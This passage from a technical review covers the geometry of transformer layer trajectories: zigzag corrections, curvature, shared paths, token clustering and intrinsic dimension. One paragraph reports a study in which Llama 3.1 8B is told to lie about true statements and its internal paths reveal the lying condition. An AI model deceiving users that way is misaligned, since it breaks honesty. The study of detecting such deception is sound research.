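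In that idealised case, the cosine between the state after l steps and the next state is √(l/(l+1)). It rises from 0.71 after one step to 0.95 after nine and 0.98 after 31. Every layer adds the same amount of new material, even though a plot of this curve could suggest that the representation settles in the late layers. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) makes a similar point with a score for how many distinct states a model passes through, which ranges from 1 to the number of layers, L. Even if the updates have nothing in common, the score is 2L/(L+1), or 1.94 for a 32-layer model. The paper calls this a geometric property of accumulation that gives no information about what each layer computes.

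The high cosine is still informative. Each layer in these models rescales its input before using it, so a small rotation is a small change in what the next layer receives. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) argues that growing vectors therefore weaken the late layers, which need ever larger updates to turn the representation. A study that claims a document's representation has "settled" should report both cosine, which measures how much the direction changed, and step length, which measures the size of the layer's update.

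A third option is the cosine between a layer's output and the state to which it is added. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* interprets a positive value as strengthening an existing feature, zero as writing a new one, and a negative value as erasing one. This interpretation assumes that different features are orthogonal.

### How single words move

Di Sipio, Diaz-Rodriguez and Serrano (2025), in *The Curved Spacetime of Transformer Architectures*, compared real layer paths with random ones. They took one noun or verb from each of 100 sentences and followed it through 12 encoders. For every path they then generated 1,000 artificial ones with the same step lengths but random directions. Four of the models show how much the results vary:

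| Model | Layers | Turns below 80° | Turns above 100° | Length-to-chord ratio | Ratio with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 6 | 18% | 14% | 3.29 | 2.39 |
| BERT base | 12 | 2% | 2% | 5.29 | 3.42 |
| DeBERTa base | 12 | 2% | 21% | 2.71 | 2.63 |
| BERT large | 24 | 23% | 5% | 10.07 | 4.72 |

The random paths had practically no turns outside 80° to 100°, and all 12 models had a higher ratio than their random counterparts, so the models' steps are not random. However, the two measures suggest different structures. In BERT large, successive steps are more often aligned than opposed, as they would be on a fairly direct path, but the ratio is twice the random value, so the chord is only about half as long as random steps would make it. This requires many steps to oppose others several layers away. The word's vector seems to move away in gentle curves and then come part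 of the way back. DeBERTa base, by contrast, has many sharp turns but a ratio close to random.

Di Sipio and colleagues take these results as evidence that the representation space is curved, by analogy with general relativity. But a path can also bend in a flat space, and their comparison rules out only random steps as an explanation for the bending.

They also tested whether context bends a word's path. In 50 sets of sentences, they compared an ambiguous word, such as "bank" in "They went to the river bank yesterday", with the same word after removing either "river" or "yesterday". In BERT, removing "river" changed the path's endpoint and turns more than removing "yesterday" did. This is consistent with context shaping the path, but in this example removing "river" also moves "bank" one place to the left, while removing "yesterday" does not. BERT adds a position vector to each embedding,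 so some of the difference may come from the new position.

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found a more regular pattern in decoders. It measured the cosine between every pair of layer steps over about 100,000 tokens of Wikipedia text. In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), adjacent steps had an average cosine of about −0.2, a turn of about 102°, which means that each layer partly reverses what the previous one wrote. For some pairs of layers the average was as low as −0.4, or 114°. Steps further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. This reversal between adjacent layers is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers and absent in GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

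Zigzagging makes a path longer for the same net movement. If a path has 32 equal steps, with a cosine of −0.2 between consecutive steps and right angles between all other pairs, its length-to-chord ratio is 7.2, compared with 5.7 if all the steps were at right angles to each other.

Patrawala and colleagues have good evidence that the reversal is learned. In OLMo 7B it was missing after 5% of training, had begun to appear in the middle layers by 21%, and kept spreading afterwards. It is also a response to the previous layer, not just a coincidence of directions. When they scaled up a layer's contribution before passing it on, the next layer's opposition to it grew roughly linearly. When they removed the contribution, the next layer often restored part of it.

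A token's representation zigzags more when more text precedes it. Patrawala and colleagues counted every pair of adjacent steps with a cosine below −0.1 as one correction, and found about one additional correction per token for every 1,000 tokens of preceding text. In texts that Llama 3.1 8B wrote, newline tokens averaged 12.4 corrections, the word "sustainability" averaged 7.6, and the marker at the start of the text had none. They suggest that one layer adds several possible readings of a token and the next layer uses more context to remove the wrong ones, but they did not test this explanation directly.

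### Reasoning prompts and reworded phrases

Pandey and colleagues report much gentler turns. They averaged the token vectors of each of their 150 short prompts and measured the resulting paths in three decoders with at most 1.5 billion parameters. Prompts that required several steps of reasoning produced sharper turns than simple rewordings:

| Measurement | GPT-2 | TinyLlama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
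| Mean turning angle, reasoning | 0.78 rad (45°) | 0.83 rad (48°) | 0.71 rad (41°) |
| Mean turning angle, rewordings | 0.31 rad (18°) | 0.29 rad (17°) | 0.27 rad (15°) |
| Layers with the sharpest turns | 2–5 of 12 | 5–10 of 22 | 5–9 of 28 |
| Depth at which ambiguous words separate | 22% | 23% | 21% |
| Growth of that separation | 5.6 times | 4.9 times | 5.1 times |

Analogies fell in between, at 0.54 to 0.61 rad. In untrained copies of the models, the types of prompt differed by less than 0.05 rad. Pandey and colleagues conclude that curvature could measure how much computation a task needs.

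The experiment on ambiguous words used 15 pairs of contexts, such as a river bank and a savings bank, and measured the distance between the word's two representations at each layer. The distance started near zero, began to grow at about 20–25% of depth, and rose steadily to the last layer, so the model does not appear to disambiguate the word at one particular layer. In matched pairs with an unambiguous word, the distance hardly changed.

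They also found that prompts about animals, vehicles and emotions formed separate groups from about the middle of the network onward. They measured this separation as the mean distance to prompts outside the category minus the mean distance within it, using vectors of length 1. The difference peaked at 0.41 to 0.58, compared with 0.02 to 0.03 when they assigned the categories at random.

All these numbers are provisional, because it is unclear which results come from real models. The figure on ambiguous words has the "mock data" caption mentioned earlier. That caption gives a separation ratio of 6.5 for the curve shown, while the text gives 5.6 for GPT-2. The average distances in the text, 0.11 at the start and 0.67 at the end, would give about 6.1.

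Pandey and colleagues divide a model's layers into three phases, which they call encoding, elaboration and output preparation, and define the boundaries as one quarter and three quarters of the layers. They stress that the boundaries are consistent across models, which follows from this definition. The cosines between adjacent layers within each phase could have differed across models. In GPT-2, they were 0.35–0.55 in the first phase, 0.70–0.85 in the second and 0.60–0.70 in the third.

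These cosines are hard to reconcile with the small turning angles. A straight path can sweep through at most 180° as seen from the origin, and each turn can add at most its own angle. A path through GPT-2 has 12 steps and 11 turns, so with an average turn of 18°, the vector of a reworded phrase can rotate by at most about 375° in total. Yet even the highest cosines in the reported ranges imply a total rotation of about 508°. If the cosines are averages over all 150 prompts, the rewordings may rotate less than the other prompts, but they would have to rotate much less to stay within 375°.

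Another problem is that the prompts have only 5 to 15 tokens, so they are not documents, and an attention sink can make up as much as a fifth of the average. The paper's example of a rewording, from "cat" to "a cat", is even shorter. Reasoning prompts and rewordings also differ in vocabulary, grammar and probably length, any of which could affect the turning angle.

Averaging could explain much of the gap between the angles of 15° to 48° and the 102° of Patrawala and colleagues. Suppose one token takes the steps (1, 2) and (1, −2), while another takes (1, −2) and (1, 2). Each turns by 127°, but their average takes the steps (1, 0) and (1, 0), which is a straight line. The zigzags cancel because they point in different directions, leaving only the movement that the tokens share. The path for a whole text can therefore be smooth even if every token turns sharply. The two studies also used different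 models, and GPT-2 is the only family named in both. In GPT-2, adjacent layers do not consistently reverse each other.

Some independent evidence supports the idea that harder problems change the path. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) varied the number of reasoning steps in a task about relations and measured how closely each layer's update aligned with the current state. In almost all the Pythia models, more steps led to clearly lower alignment, which the paper takes as a sign of more new computation. Phi-1 showed the opposite trend. Alignment is a different measure from the turning angle, so these results support the general claim more than the specific numbers.

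### Straighter paths at the ends of sentences

He and colleagues worked with longer texts. They gave Qwen3-4B English stories and calculated two measures of each word's layer path. One is the length-to-chord ratio. The other, layer curvature, is 1 minus the cosine between successive steps, averaged over the layers. A right angle gives a value of 1, and the average turn that Patrawala and colleagues found would give 1.2. Both measures start at the first layer's output, not at the embedding.

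Curvature and ratio both fell at the last word of a sentence, which is the straightening mentioned earlier, and recovered on the next word. He and colleagues checked whether this was a side effect of how demanding the last word is. For each word, they counted the grammatical links that were still open, added up the distances to earlier words whose links it completed, and measured how much its meaning differed from the four words before it. A regression with these three measures, the word's position and the story fitted clearly better when it also included whether the word ended a sentence.

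Knowing that a sentence had ended helped much less in predicting surprisal, which measures how unexpected a word is to the model. Surprisal and the distance between consecutive word vectors both peaked on the first word of the next sentence. Local intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which nearby representations vary, peaked on the last word of the sentence that had ended. The end of a sentence therefore affects the path of the model's internal representations in a way that its next-word probabilities barely reflect.

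Punctuation may account for part of this mark. He and colleagues average the vectors of all tokens in a word, including any attached punctuation. The last word of a sentence therefore nearly always includes a full stop or a similar sign, while most other words include none. Averaging over several tokens can straighten a path by itself, as in the example with two tokens above. But Patrawala and colleagues found that punctuation tends to zigzag more than ordinary words in Llama 3.1 8B, which would have the opposite effect. Comparing sentence ends with words before a comma, or leaving punctuation out of the average, would help to separate the effect of punctuation from that of the sentence end.

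### Following many texts at once

One text's path through the layers cannot show whether different texts move apart or keep their relative positions, so Jiang and colleagues follow a set of texts. Their framework, Layer-wise Representation Dynamics, combines three measures.

**Motion of the dominant subspace.** This method centres the texts' vectors at each layer and finds the r directions along which the texts differ most. The same r is used for every layer and is chosen so that these directions cover 95% of the variance in the final layer. The r directions span a subspace, such as a plane if r is 2. The distance between two layers is the square root of the sum of the squares of the r principal angles between their subspaces. For example, two planes that meet in a line at 30° have principal angles of 0° and 30° and a distance of 0.52 rad. The distance between adjacent layers is the "speed"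 of the path.

For its curvature they take three successive layers, draw a triangle with the three distances as its sides, and compute

curvature = 4 × area / (product of the three sides)

This curvature is 1 divided by the radius of the circle through the triangle's corners. In the four-state path at the start of this section, the first three states form a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 and area 6, so their curvature is 24/60 = 0.4. The curvature for the last three states is 0.14.

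**Retention of nearest neighbours.** This is the overlap score described earlier, calculated with 20 neighbours for each of up to 500 texts. It divides the number of neighbours that two adjacent layers share by the number that appear at either. If 15 of the 20 neighbours stay, it is 15/25 = 0.6. (Information imbalance, another measure of how neighbourhoods change, works with distance ranks instead.)

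One method measures how closely the grouping of texts at one layer agrees with the grouping at the final layer. It links each text to its 30 nearest neighbours and keeps only links shorter than a threshold, so that the texts fall into connected groups. It then calculates how much a text's group at one layer reveals about its group at the final layer, and adds up the results over a range of thresholds.

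The averages for the 31 models, most of them given earlier, hide a wide range of curvature peaks in two of the three groups:

| Type of model | Models | Mean depth of the curvature peak | Lowest and highest | Neighbour retention, last third minus first third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder embedders | 13 | 0.56 | 0.08 to 0.99 | +0.015 |
| Decoder embedders | 12 | 0.89 | 0.87 to 0.95 | +0.144 |
| Base language models | 6 | 0.78 | 0.38 to 0.92 | +0.121 |

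The encoders vary widely around their average of 0.56. E5-base, GTE-base and BGE-base all build on the same 12-layer BERT, but their curvature peaks at 0.11, 0.50 and 0.77 of depth. Since they share an architecture, these differences must come from training. The decoder embedders vary much less, partly because eight of the 12 build on Mistral-7B. All eight peak at 0.87, close to Mistral-7B's own 0.86. Among the base models, the small GPT-2 lowers the average with a peak at 0.38. Jiang and colleagues also used each model's recommended pooling, so some differences between the groups may come from the pooling.

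It is also doubtful that the peak marks the sharpest turn, because this kind of curvature depends on step length as well as angle. Doubling all the distances in a path halves its curvature but leaves its turning angles unchanged. For two steps of equal length s that meet at a turn of φ, the curvature is 2 sin(φ/2)/s, so it rises with shorter steps as well as sharper turns. The published averages suggest that step length accounts for most of the differences between models. GPT-2 has a mean curvature of 0.813 and a mean speed of 2.2, while Llama-3.2-1B has 0.110 and 14.5. The product of the two is between 1.6 and 1.8 for every model except Falcon-7B (2.1). If the same holds within a model, a late peak in curvature may show where the subspace moves least. That would fit the decoders, whose neighbours also change least in the late layers.

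In the embedding models, classification texts had slightly higher curvature than retrieval texts, and retrieval texts had slightly higher speed. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the different geometry of the tasks, but both measures could be reflecting a single difference between the texts.

### Choosing models and removing layers

Jiang and colleagues tested whether their measures have practical uses, such as choosing an embedding model without labelled data. For each task, they correlated each measure with the benchmark scores of 25 models. The distance between the first and last subspaces predicted the scores best, with a rank correlation that averaged 0.64 and was significant on 28 of the 30 tasks. The mean correlation was 0.58 for neighbour retention in the late layers and 0.52 for agreement with the final layer.

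The best-performing distance cannot exceed (π/2)√r, where r is the number of directions, so its maximum is 15.7 for 100 directions and 31.4 for 400. A model can therefore score higher simply because its final vectors spread over more directions. The 25 models also include eight relatives of Mistral-7B, so fewer than 25 are independent. On six base models, the correlation with a test of general knowledge was again 0.64, but with so few models this could easily be due to chance.

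The other use is pruning, which means leaving out layers to save computation. They tried this with five models on three tasks, without retraining, and always kept the first three and last three layers. Each measure supplied a rule for which of the remaining layers to skip: those where the subspace moves and bends least, those that keep the most neighbours, or those that already agree best with the final layer. This is the change in score after skipping 15% of the eligible layers:

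| Rule for skipping layers | Mean change | Median change |
|---|---|---|
| Best agreement with the final layer | −2.4% | −1.3% |
| Random choice | −5.9% | −5.4% |
| Deepest layers | −14.8% | −8.7% |
| Most neighbours kept | −15.1% | −7.3% |
| Least motion and bending | −19.6% | −15.1% |

Agreement with the final layer also did best at 20%, and it had the best median at every level. The median is better evidence than the mean, which depends heavily on two of the 15 combinations of model and task. In those two, skipping layers raised the score by more than 40%, which reflects the full model's poor performance there more than the merit of the rule. Without them, the rule's mean at 15% would be −9.1%, compared with −5.4% for random choice.

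The failure of the other two rules reveals more about the path itself. When Jiang and colleagues skipped the layers that kept the most neighbours, E5-large lost 75% of its score on a search task with financial questions, but it lost only 0.4% when they skipped layers at random. A layer can therefore leave nearly every text among the same neighbours and still make changes that later layers depend on.

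## The path that all texts share

At each layer, a model shifts the last-token representations of two unrelated passages in much the same direction. The passages differ mainly in how far each one deviates from this shared movement.

Like an attention sink in an averaged text, the shared part raises the cosine similarity even between texts whose contents have nothing in common.

### *Walden* in pieces of 50 tokens

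In *Lines of Thought in Large Language Models*, Sarfati, Liu and colleagues (2024) cut Henry David Thoreau's *Walden* into 50-token chunks, ignoring sentence boundaries. They ran between 3,000 and 14,000 chunks through GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 24 layers and 1,024-dimensional vectors. For each chunk they kept only the last token's hidden states, because the model predicts the next word from that token.

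At each layer, they put the states in a matrix with 1,024 rows and one column per chunk, then applied a singular value decomposition. This finds perpendicular directions in the model's space and gives each a singular value, which measures how far the states extend along it. The method resembles PCA, but they did not subtract the average first, so the leading direction should mostly point towards the average state. When they plotted the paths of 1,000 chunks along the last layer's three leading directions, the paths formed a tight bundle around a common curve.

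To find out how many directions matter, they looked at the model's predictions instead of distances. They kept only the K leading directions after each layer and compared the resulting next-word probabilities with the original ones, using the KL divergence, which is 0 when two distributions agree. With K = 256, a quarter of the directions at each layer, the divergence was only about 10% of its value for two unrelated texts, so that many directions are enough to recover most of the prediction.

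The leading directions rotate a little at every layer, so together they eventually use the whole space, including the other three quarters. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the bundle as a curved surface of about 256 dimensions inside a space of 1,024. The estimate of 256 comes from GPT-2 medium and a single book.

### Rotate, stretch, add noise

If the whole bundle only rotated and stretched, one formula would predict every text's position at a later layer. Sarfati and colleagues wrote it as

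x(s) = R(s) Λ R(t)ᵀ x(t) + w

where x(t) is the state after layer t and s is a later layer. R(t)ᵀ expresses the state as coordinates along layer t's singular directions. Λ multiplies each coordinate by the ratio of the later singular value to the earlier one, and R(s) places the results along layer s's directions. The last term, w, is whatever the prediction misses.

In a two-dimensional example, layer 10 has horizontal and vertical directions with singular values 4 and 2. Layer 14 has the same directions turned 90° anticlockwise, with singular values 8 and 3. Stretching a text at (2, 1) by 8/4 horizontally and 3/2 vertically moves it to (4, 1.5), and the rotation then moves it to (−1.5, 4). If the model actually takes the text to (−1, 4.2), the difference, w, is (0.5, 0.2).

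The misses averaged zero and followed a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, except in the early layers. Their variance in each coordinate at layer s was close to α·exp(λs), where α sets the overall size and λ the rate of growth. For GPT-2 medium, λ is about 0.18, so the variance doubles about every four layers and grows 63-fold between layers 1 and 24.

The real path is deterministic, so the same chunk always takes exactly the same route. The "noise" represents the part of the layers' effect on a particular text that a single linear map for all texts cannot express. Sarfati and colleagues suggest that the meaning of a text lies in this individual variability rather than in the average route.

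Oddly, the variance in the formula depends only on the layer being predicted, not on how far ahead that layer is, so the error is as large one layer ahead as ten layers ahead. This may be because the model pairs directions by rank, and directions with nearly equal singular values can swap ranks from one layer to the next. The continuous-time version of the model does not reproduce this, because the noise it adds over one layer has only 1 − exp(−0.18), or 16%, of the measured variance. Simulated paths from layer 12 to layer 16 still matched the real distributions closely, but the comparison covered only the four leading directions.

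Three controls show what produces the common route:

| Input and model | What the paths did |
|---|---|
| Random tokens, trained GPT-2 | Followed a similar route, but a linear classifier could tell them from real text at every layer |
| *Walden*, untrained GPT-2 | Ran straight and nearly parallel, and the noise formula failed |
| *Walden*, layers 13 to 24 reset to random weights | Stopped near their positions at layer 12 and drifted around them |

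Even gibberish roughly follows this path, so the path depends more on the trained weights than on the text. Results from the half-reset model also show that the second half of the network does not simply continue in the direction set by the first half.

### Other models and the odd last layer

Sarfati and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama 2 7B, where λ is 0.27 and the variance doubles every 2.6 layers. Mistral 7B and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 also fit the pattern, except at the last layer, where the error of the linear prediction is far larger than the formula predicts. The researchers did not report this anomaly for Llama 2. Predictions for the first layers were inaccurate in every model.

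They conjecture that fine-tuning has changed the first and last layers most. A more mundane possible cause is the final rescaling that the Transformers library includes in its last saved state. No linear map can reproduce this rescaling, because it divides each vector by a number that depends on that vector. They left this step out for GPT-2, and if it entered the paths of the newer models, it would cause such a jump. But the jump should then have appeared in Llama 2 too, so this explanation is incomplete. Late layers also function differently from middle ones, which a later section covers.

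Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, found the shared path in a somewhat larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. They found that the last tokens of 1,000 short Wikipedia passages followed a consistent curved path in a PCA fitted to all layers together. The paper mentions similar preliminary results for Gemma 2 but shows no data.

### How much of each step is shared

*The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* measures the shared movement in two small Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. Each path belongs to one word and averages the hidden states at every position where that word comes next. The path of "dog", for example, includes the state at "the" in "he walked the dog". Across 25,268 such paths in the smaller model, movement common to all of them accounted for a median of 76% of the squared length of a layer's step.

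If the parts specific to each word are unrelated, two words' steps have a cosine of about 0.76. The word-specific part is still about half as long as the whole step (√0.24 ≈ 0.49), so it is smaller than the shared movement but not negligible. It is probably larger for single texts, because averaging over contexts removes much of what is particular to each.

The same work tested the assumptions behind *Lines of Thought*. A linear map plus a constant shift captured the averaged steps, leaving only 3% for a nonlinear map to explain. For individual states, the median nonlinear share across layers was 17%. The linear model is therefore a fair approximation for the texts as a group, but a weaker one for any single text.

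Treating the remainder as fresh noise at every layer fails more clearly. The simulated words ended up too close together, with only 0.53 times the real spread in the middle of the network. When each simulated word instead kept the sequence of errors of one real word, the spread was 0.93 to 1.19 times the real spread at every layer before the final rescaling. So a word's deviation at one layer carries over to the next, as one would expect if the deviation encodes something about the word.

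The deviations can also show what the model is doing. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct whether statements were true, telling it either to be honest or to lie. The paths for the two instructions began close together, diverged at about layer 9 of 32, and could be used to predict well which task the model was attempting and how it would behave. The split may look cleaner than it is, because the paper draws the paths along directions chosen to separate these conditions, and because prompts that end in the same token must start from the same embedding in a Llama model.

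### Growing steps and the line-shape score

Shared paths could be straight or crooked. Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, measured their straightness in more than 30 open models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, on 1,200 benchmark prompts. Their line-shape score resembles the length-to-chord ratio, but it first rescales every step to length 1 so that a few long steps cannot dominate. For L layers it is

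line-shape score = L / |u(1) + u(2) + … + u(L)|

where u(l) is the direction of the step at layer l. As with that ratio, a straight path scores 1 and perpendicular steps give √L, or 5.7 for 32 layers.

The average score was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones. Training makes the paths straighter than random ones, but 4.25 is still much closer to 5.7, the score for a random path, than to 1, the score for a straight line. Aubry and colleagues nevertheless call this a considerable degree of linearity. In a 32-layer model, a score of 4.25 requires an average cosine of only 0.025 between pairs of steps, an angle of 88.6°.

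This also resolves an apparent conflict with the zigzags that Patrawala and colleagues found. Each layer can partly undo the previous layer's step while the path as a whole drifts slowly in one direction. If neighbouring steps have a cosine of −0.2, a cosine of 0.04 between all the other pairs is enough to bring the score down to 4.25.

In most of the trained models, hidden states grew roughly exponentially with depth, with each layer multiplying their length by a similar factor, while in untrained models each layer added a step of similar length. If each step is 10% longer than the one before, the last eight steps of a 32-layer model make up 56% of the total path length. A single growth rate is only a rough summary, however, because Fernando and Guitchounts found that step lengths in Llama 3.1 8B were fairly constant in the early layers and grew most steeply in the last third.

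Aubry and colleagues explain the growth by what they call coupling. They calculated each layer's Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in the layer's contribution for any small change in its input. The singular vectors of this matrix show which input changes the layer responds to most and in which directions it responds. In trained models different layers shared many of these directions, and in untrained ones they did not. If every layer applied the same matrix A, then

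x(l+1) = (I + A) x(l)

and a component that A scales by s would grow by the factor 1 + s at each layer, which is exponential growth.

Average coupling predicted models' scores on a public leaderboard with an R² of 0.8, better than the number of parameters, depth or width did. The correlation is with coupling, not with the line-shape score, so it doesn't show that models with straighter paths score higher. Many of the models are closely related, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of models.

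Aubry and colleagues' explanation for the exponential growth requires each layer to write in the directions it reads from, in addition to coupling. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026) tested this in newer models in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*. In Llama 3.1 8B, the overlap between the directions a layer's own contribution reads and writes stayed below about 0.20, where 1 is a complete match. In Llama, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B, the directions in which one layer responded most strongly barely overlapped with those to which the next was most sensitive. Coupling could still hold in these models, because it compares inputs with inputs and outputs with outputs, but it would not then explain the growth in the way Aubry and colleagues propose.

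### Do tokens collapse into one point?

A separate body of theory studies what happens to the tokens within one text. It treats each token as a point on a sphere, because normalisation fixes the vectors' lengths, and attention as a force that pulls the points together. If two tokens start at right angles, at (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each layer replaces each token with three quarters of itself plus one quarter of the other, the angle between them falls from 90° to 53° after one layer, 28° after two and 14° after three.

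This prediction concerns tokens within a single text, whereas *Lines of Thought* examines the last tokens of separate texts, which never interact. All the tokens of a text could merge without bringing any two texts closer together.

In a decoder, the first token attends only to itself, so it acts as an anchor for the others. The value matrix determines what attention copies between tokens. *Attention Can Hold Tokens Apart* (2026) cites a 2024 theorem by Karagodin and colleagues that if this matrix is the identity, all tokens end in a single cluster, whatever the queries and keys are. The result can fail with other value matrices. The paper constructs an arrangement of three tokens, all at least 90° apart, to which the system returns after a small disturbance.

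Other recent results change the prediction in different ways:

- *Clustered Attractor Manifolds and Dynamical Condensation in Self-Attention* (2026) shows that separate clusters can be stable in a minimal attention model, while attention spread too broadly leads to collapse.
- Fedorov, Sander and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering in Deep Stochastic Transformers*, proved that random initial value matrices prevent collapse to a single cluster as the number of layers goes to infinity. Two tokens can instead be drawn to opposite points of the sphere.
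- Isobe, Inoue and Imaizumi (2026), in *Training-Induced Escape from Token Clustering in a Mean-Field Formulation of Transformers*, let training change the feed-forward blocks but kept attention fixed. In their model tokens cluster early, stay clustered through the middle layers and can escape near the end.

Measurements on real models suggest that training counteracts collapse. An informal test in 2026 compared GPT-2 Large with a copy whose weights were random but had the same overall size. By layer 5 of the random copy, most pairs of tokens had a cosine similarity above 0.9. Tokens in the trained model stayed much further apart, though about half still belonged to small clusters.

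ALBERT, an encoder that applies one layer's weights repeatedly, allowed a more direct test because it can run for more repetitions than its designers intended. The base version normally uses 12. Its tokens stayed spread out for roughly that many repetitions, but when it ran for 24, they collapsed at around the 20th, with every cosine close to 1. Training had apparently delayed the collapse for about as long as the model normally runs. These models date from 2018 to 2020, and the comparison used fewer than ten texts. It also left the shared component in the cosines, which could exaggerate the collapse of the random copies.

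The trained GPT-2 Large does not follow the three phases that Isobe and colleagues predicted either. Its tokens moved apart through the middle layers and came closer together only at the end, which is roughly the reverse of the prediction.

The evidence for larger models is less direct. *OrthoRank* (2025) examined Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that tokens grow more similar to the first token, the attention sink, from layer to layer. This fits the idea of an anchor. But their similarity to an ordinary token, the one at position 50, showed no consistent trend. That similarity would also have risen if all tokens were becoming more alike.

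### Is the shared path an attractor?

An attractor is a set of states that nearby states approach and then stay close to when the same rule applies repeatedly. This strict definition does not fit most transformers, which use different weights at every layer and stop after a few dozen layers. It does fit the collapsed state that appears in ALBERT, which reuses its weights, after too many repetitions. The shared path would count as an attractor in a looser sense if a state pushed off it returned to it.

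In a 2025 study of Llama 3.1 8B, Fernando and Guitchounts took a single prompt, "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that.", and moved its state to points on a grid in the plane of the first two principal components. States displaced at layers 7, 15 and 23 tended to return towards the undisturbed path. States displaced at layer 0 or layer 31 often ended far from it, though at layer 31 there are almost no layers left in which to return. Fernando and Guitchounts call the behaviour "akin to a pseudo-attractor".

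Even that may overstate the result, because each state placed on the grid was rebuilt from only its two coordinates and the overall average, which erased everything else about the text. A return to the path in that plane shows that the model restores the shared movement, but not that it recovers what the text was about.

In a 2026 study, Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all the layers to measure how a small change at the start affects the final state. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effect was concentrated in about 7 of 4,096 directions. The figure was about 6 in Gemma 4 E4B and about 42 in OLMo 3 7B. In an untrained OLMo it was about 326, so training creates most of this concentration.

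A funnel of this kind does not necessarily pull states together, because the measure describes how unevenly the network stretches different directions, not whether it shrinks them. If one direction grew by a factor of 1,000 and the other 4,095 did not change, the measure would be 1.06. The measurements also leave out any correction that attention to other tokens might provide, because each token's vector passed through the layers without the rest of its text.

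Two findings count against attraction. In GPT-2 medium, the part of each text's position that the linear model misses grows with depth instead of shrinking towards zero. In *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear*, 48% of the average paths moved towards denser regions of the space, compared with 49% after shuffling. The same test gave 100% on artificial data that did flow towards dense regions.

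The shared path is better described as a channel than as an attractor. It carries every text along and, in the middle layers, corrects some large displacements. Vasilenko's *Identity as Attractor* uses the word "attractor" for paraphrases of one document whose representations lie close together at three layers. Nobody pushed those representations away to see whether they came back, so the result shows that they are similar but does not test for attraction.

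## The rise and fall of dimension across the layers

Sarfati and colleagues needed about 256 straight directions to describe the texts' shared route through GPT-2 medium, but a curved shape can extend in many straight directions and still have few independent variables. A coiled spring, for example, extends in three directions, but one number, the distance along the wire, locates any point on it. The intrinsic dimension of a set of representations is the number of variables needed to describe them locally. Estimates for language models are mostly in the tens, even where the vectors have 4,096 coordinates. They typically rise towards the middle of the network and then fall.

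### Dimension from two neighbours

The simplest estimator in common use is TwoNN, from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). For each text, it uses only the distances r1 and r2 to the nearest and second-nearest other texts.

Suppose the texts fill the space around a given text evenly, in d dimensions. The volume of a ball then grows with the radius to the power d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere in the ball of radius r2, so the chance that r2/r1 exceeds some number x is the share of that ball within r2/x of its centre, or 1/x^d. It follows that the logarithm of the ratio averages 1/d. For N texts, the estimate is

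d = N / Σ ln(r2/r1)

Three texts with ratios of 1.10, 1.20 and 1.05 have logarithms of 0.095, 0.182 and 0.049, which add up to 0.326. The estimated dimension is 3/0.326, or about 9. Three texts are far too few in practice, because the relative error from sampling alone is about 1/√N, where N is the number of texts. With 10,000 texts, this error is about 1%.

In one dimension, the second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions it is typically only 7% farther, and in twenty only 3.5%. High estimates therefore depend on small differences between distances, which noise can easily disturb.

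### Why scale matters

A rope looks one-dimensional from across a room but three-dimensional up close, where its thickness is visible. Similarly, noise adds spurious dimensions to data at very short distances. Measuring dimension over longer distances is also difficult, because the surface may curve and the density of points may change.

One remedy is to throw away some of the data at random, so that the remaining neighbours lie farther apart. Another is GRIDE, which Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, designed to be less sensitive to noise. GRIDE keeps all the points and compares the distance to the 2k-th neighbour with the distance to the k-th. In d dimensions, a ball needs a radius about 2^(1/d) times as large to hold twice as many points, so a typical ratio of 1.07 again suggests ten dimensions. More exactly,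 the ratio μ has the probability density

p(μ) = d (μ^d − 1)^(k−1) / [B(k,k) μ^(d(2k−1)+1)]

where B is the beta function, and the estimate is the d that makes the observed ratios most probable. For k = 1 the result is the TwoNN formula, as *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) points out. A larger k reduces the effect of noise but assumes an even density over a wider area. Researchers usually try several values and look for a range in which the estimate barely changes.

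### Information imbalance

Two layers can have the same dimension and still arrange the texts quite differently. Information imbalance, from *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021), measures how well the nearest neighbours in one space predict those in another. For every text, take its nearest neighbour in layer A and find that neighbour's rank in layer B, where rank 1 is the closest text. The score is

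Δ(A→B) = (2/N) × average rank in B

With 1,000 texts and an average rank of 50, the score is 2 × 50/1,000 = 0.1. If the neighbours in A are no better than random choices, their average rank in B is about 500 and the score is 1.

The score depends on the direction of comparison. In an example from the original paper, one point's nearest neighbour by vertical position is its 7th nearest by horizontal position, but its nearest neighbour by horizontal position is its 35th nearest by vertical position. Vertical position is more informative than horizontal position in that dataset. Similarly, one layer can contain most of the information in another without the reverse being true.

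### The peak in five models

In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024), Cheng, Doimo and colleagues applied both measures to OPT, Llama 3, Pythia, OLMo and Mistral. These decoders have 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and vectors of length 4,096. The researchers drew 50,000 sequences from each of three corpora: Bookcorpus (novels), WikiText-103 (Wikipedia) and the Pile, a broad mixture that includes web pages, code and books. Each sequence had 20 tokens, here meaning words and punctuation marks, and could stop mid-sentence. The hidden state of its last token represented the whole sequence.

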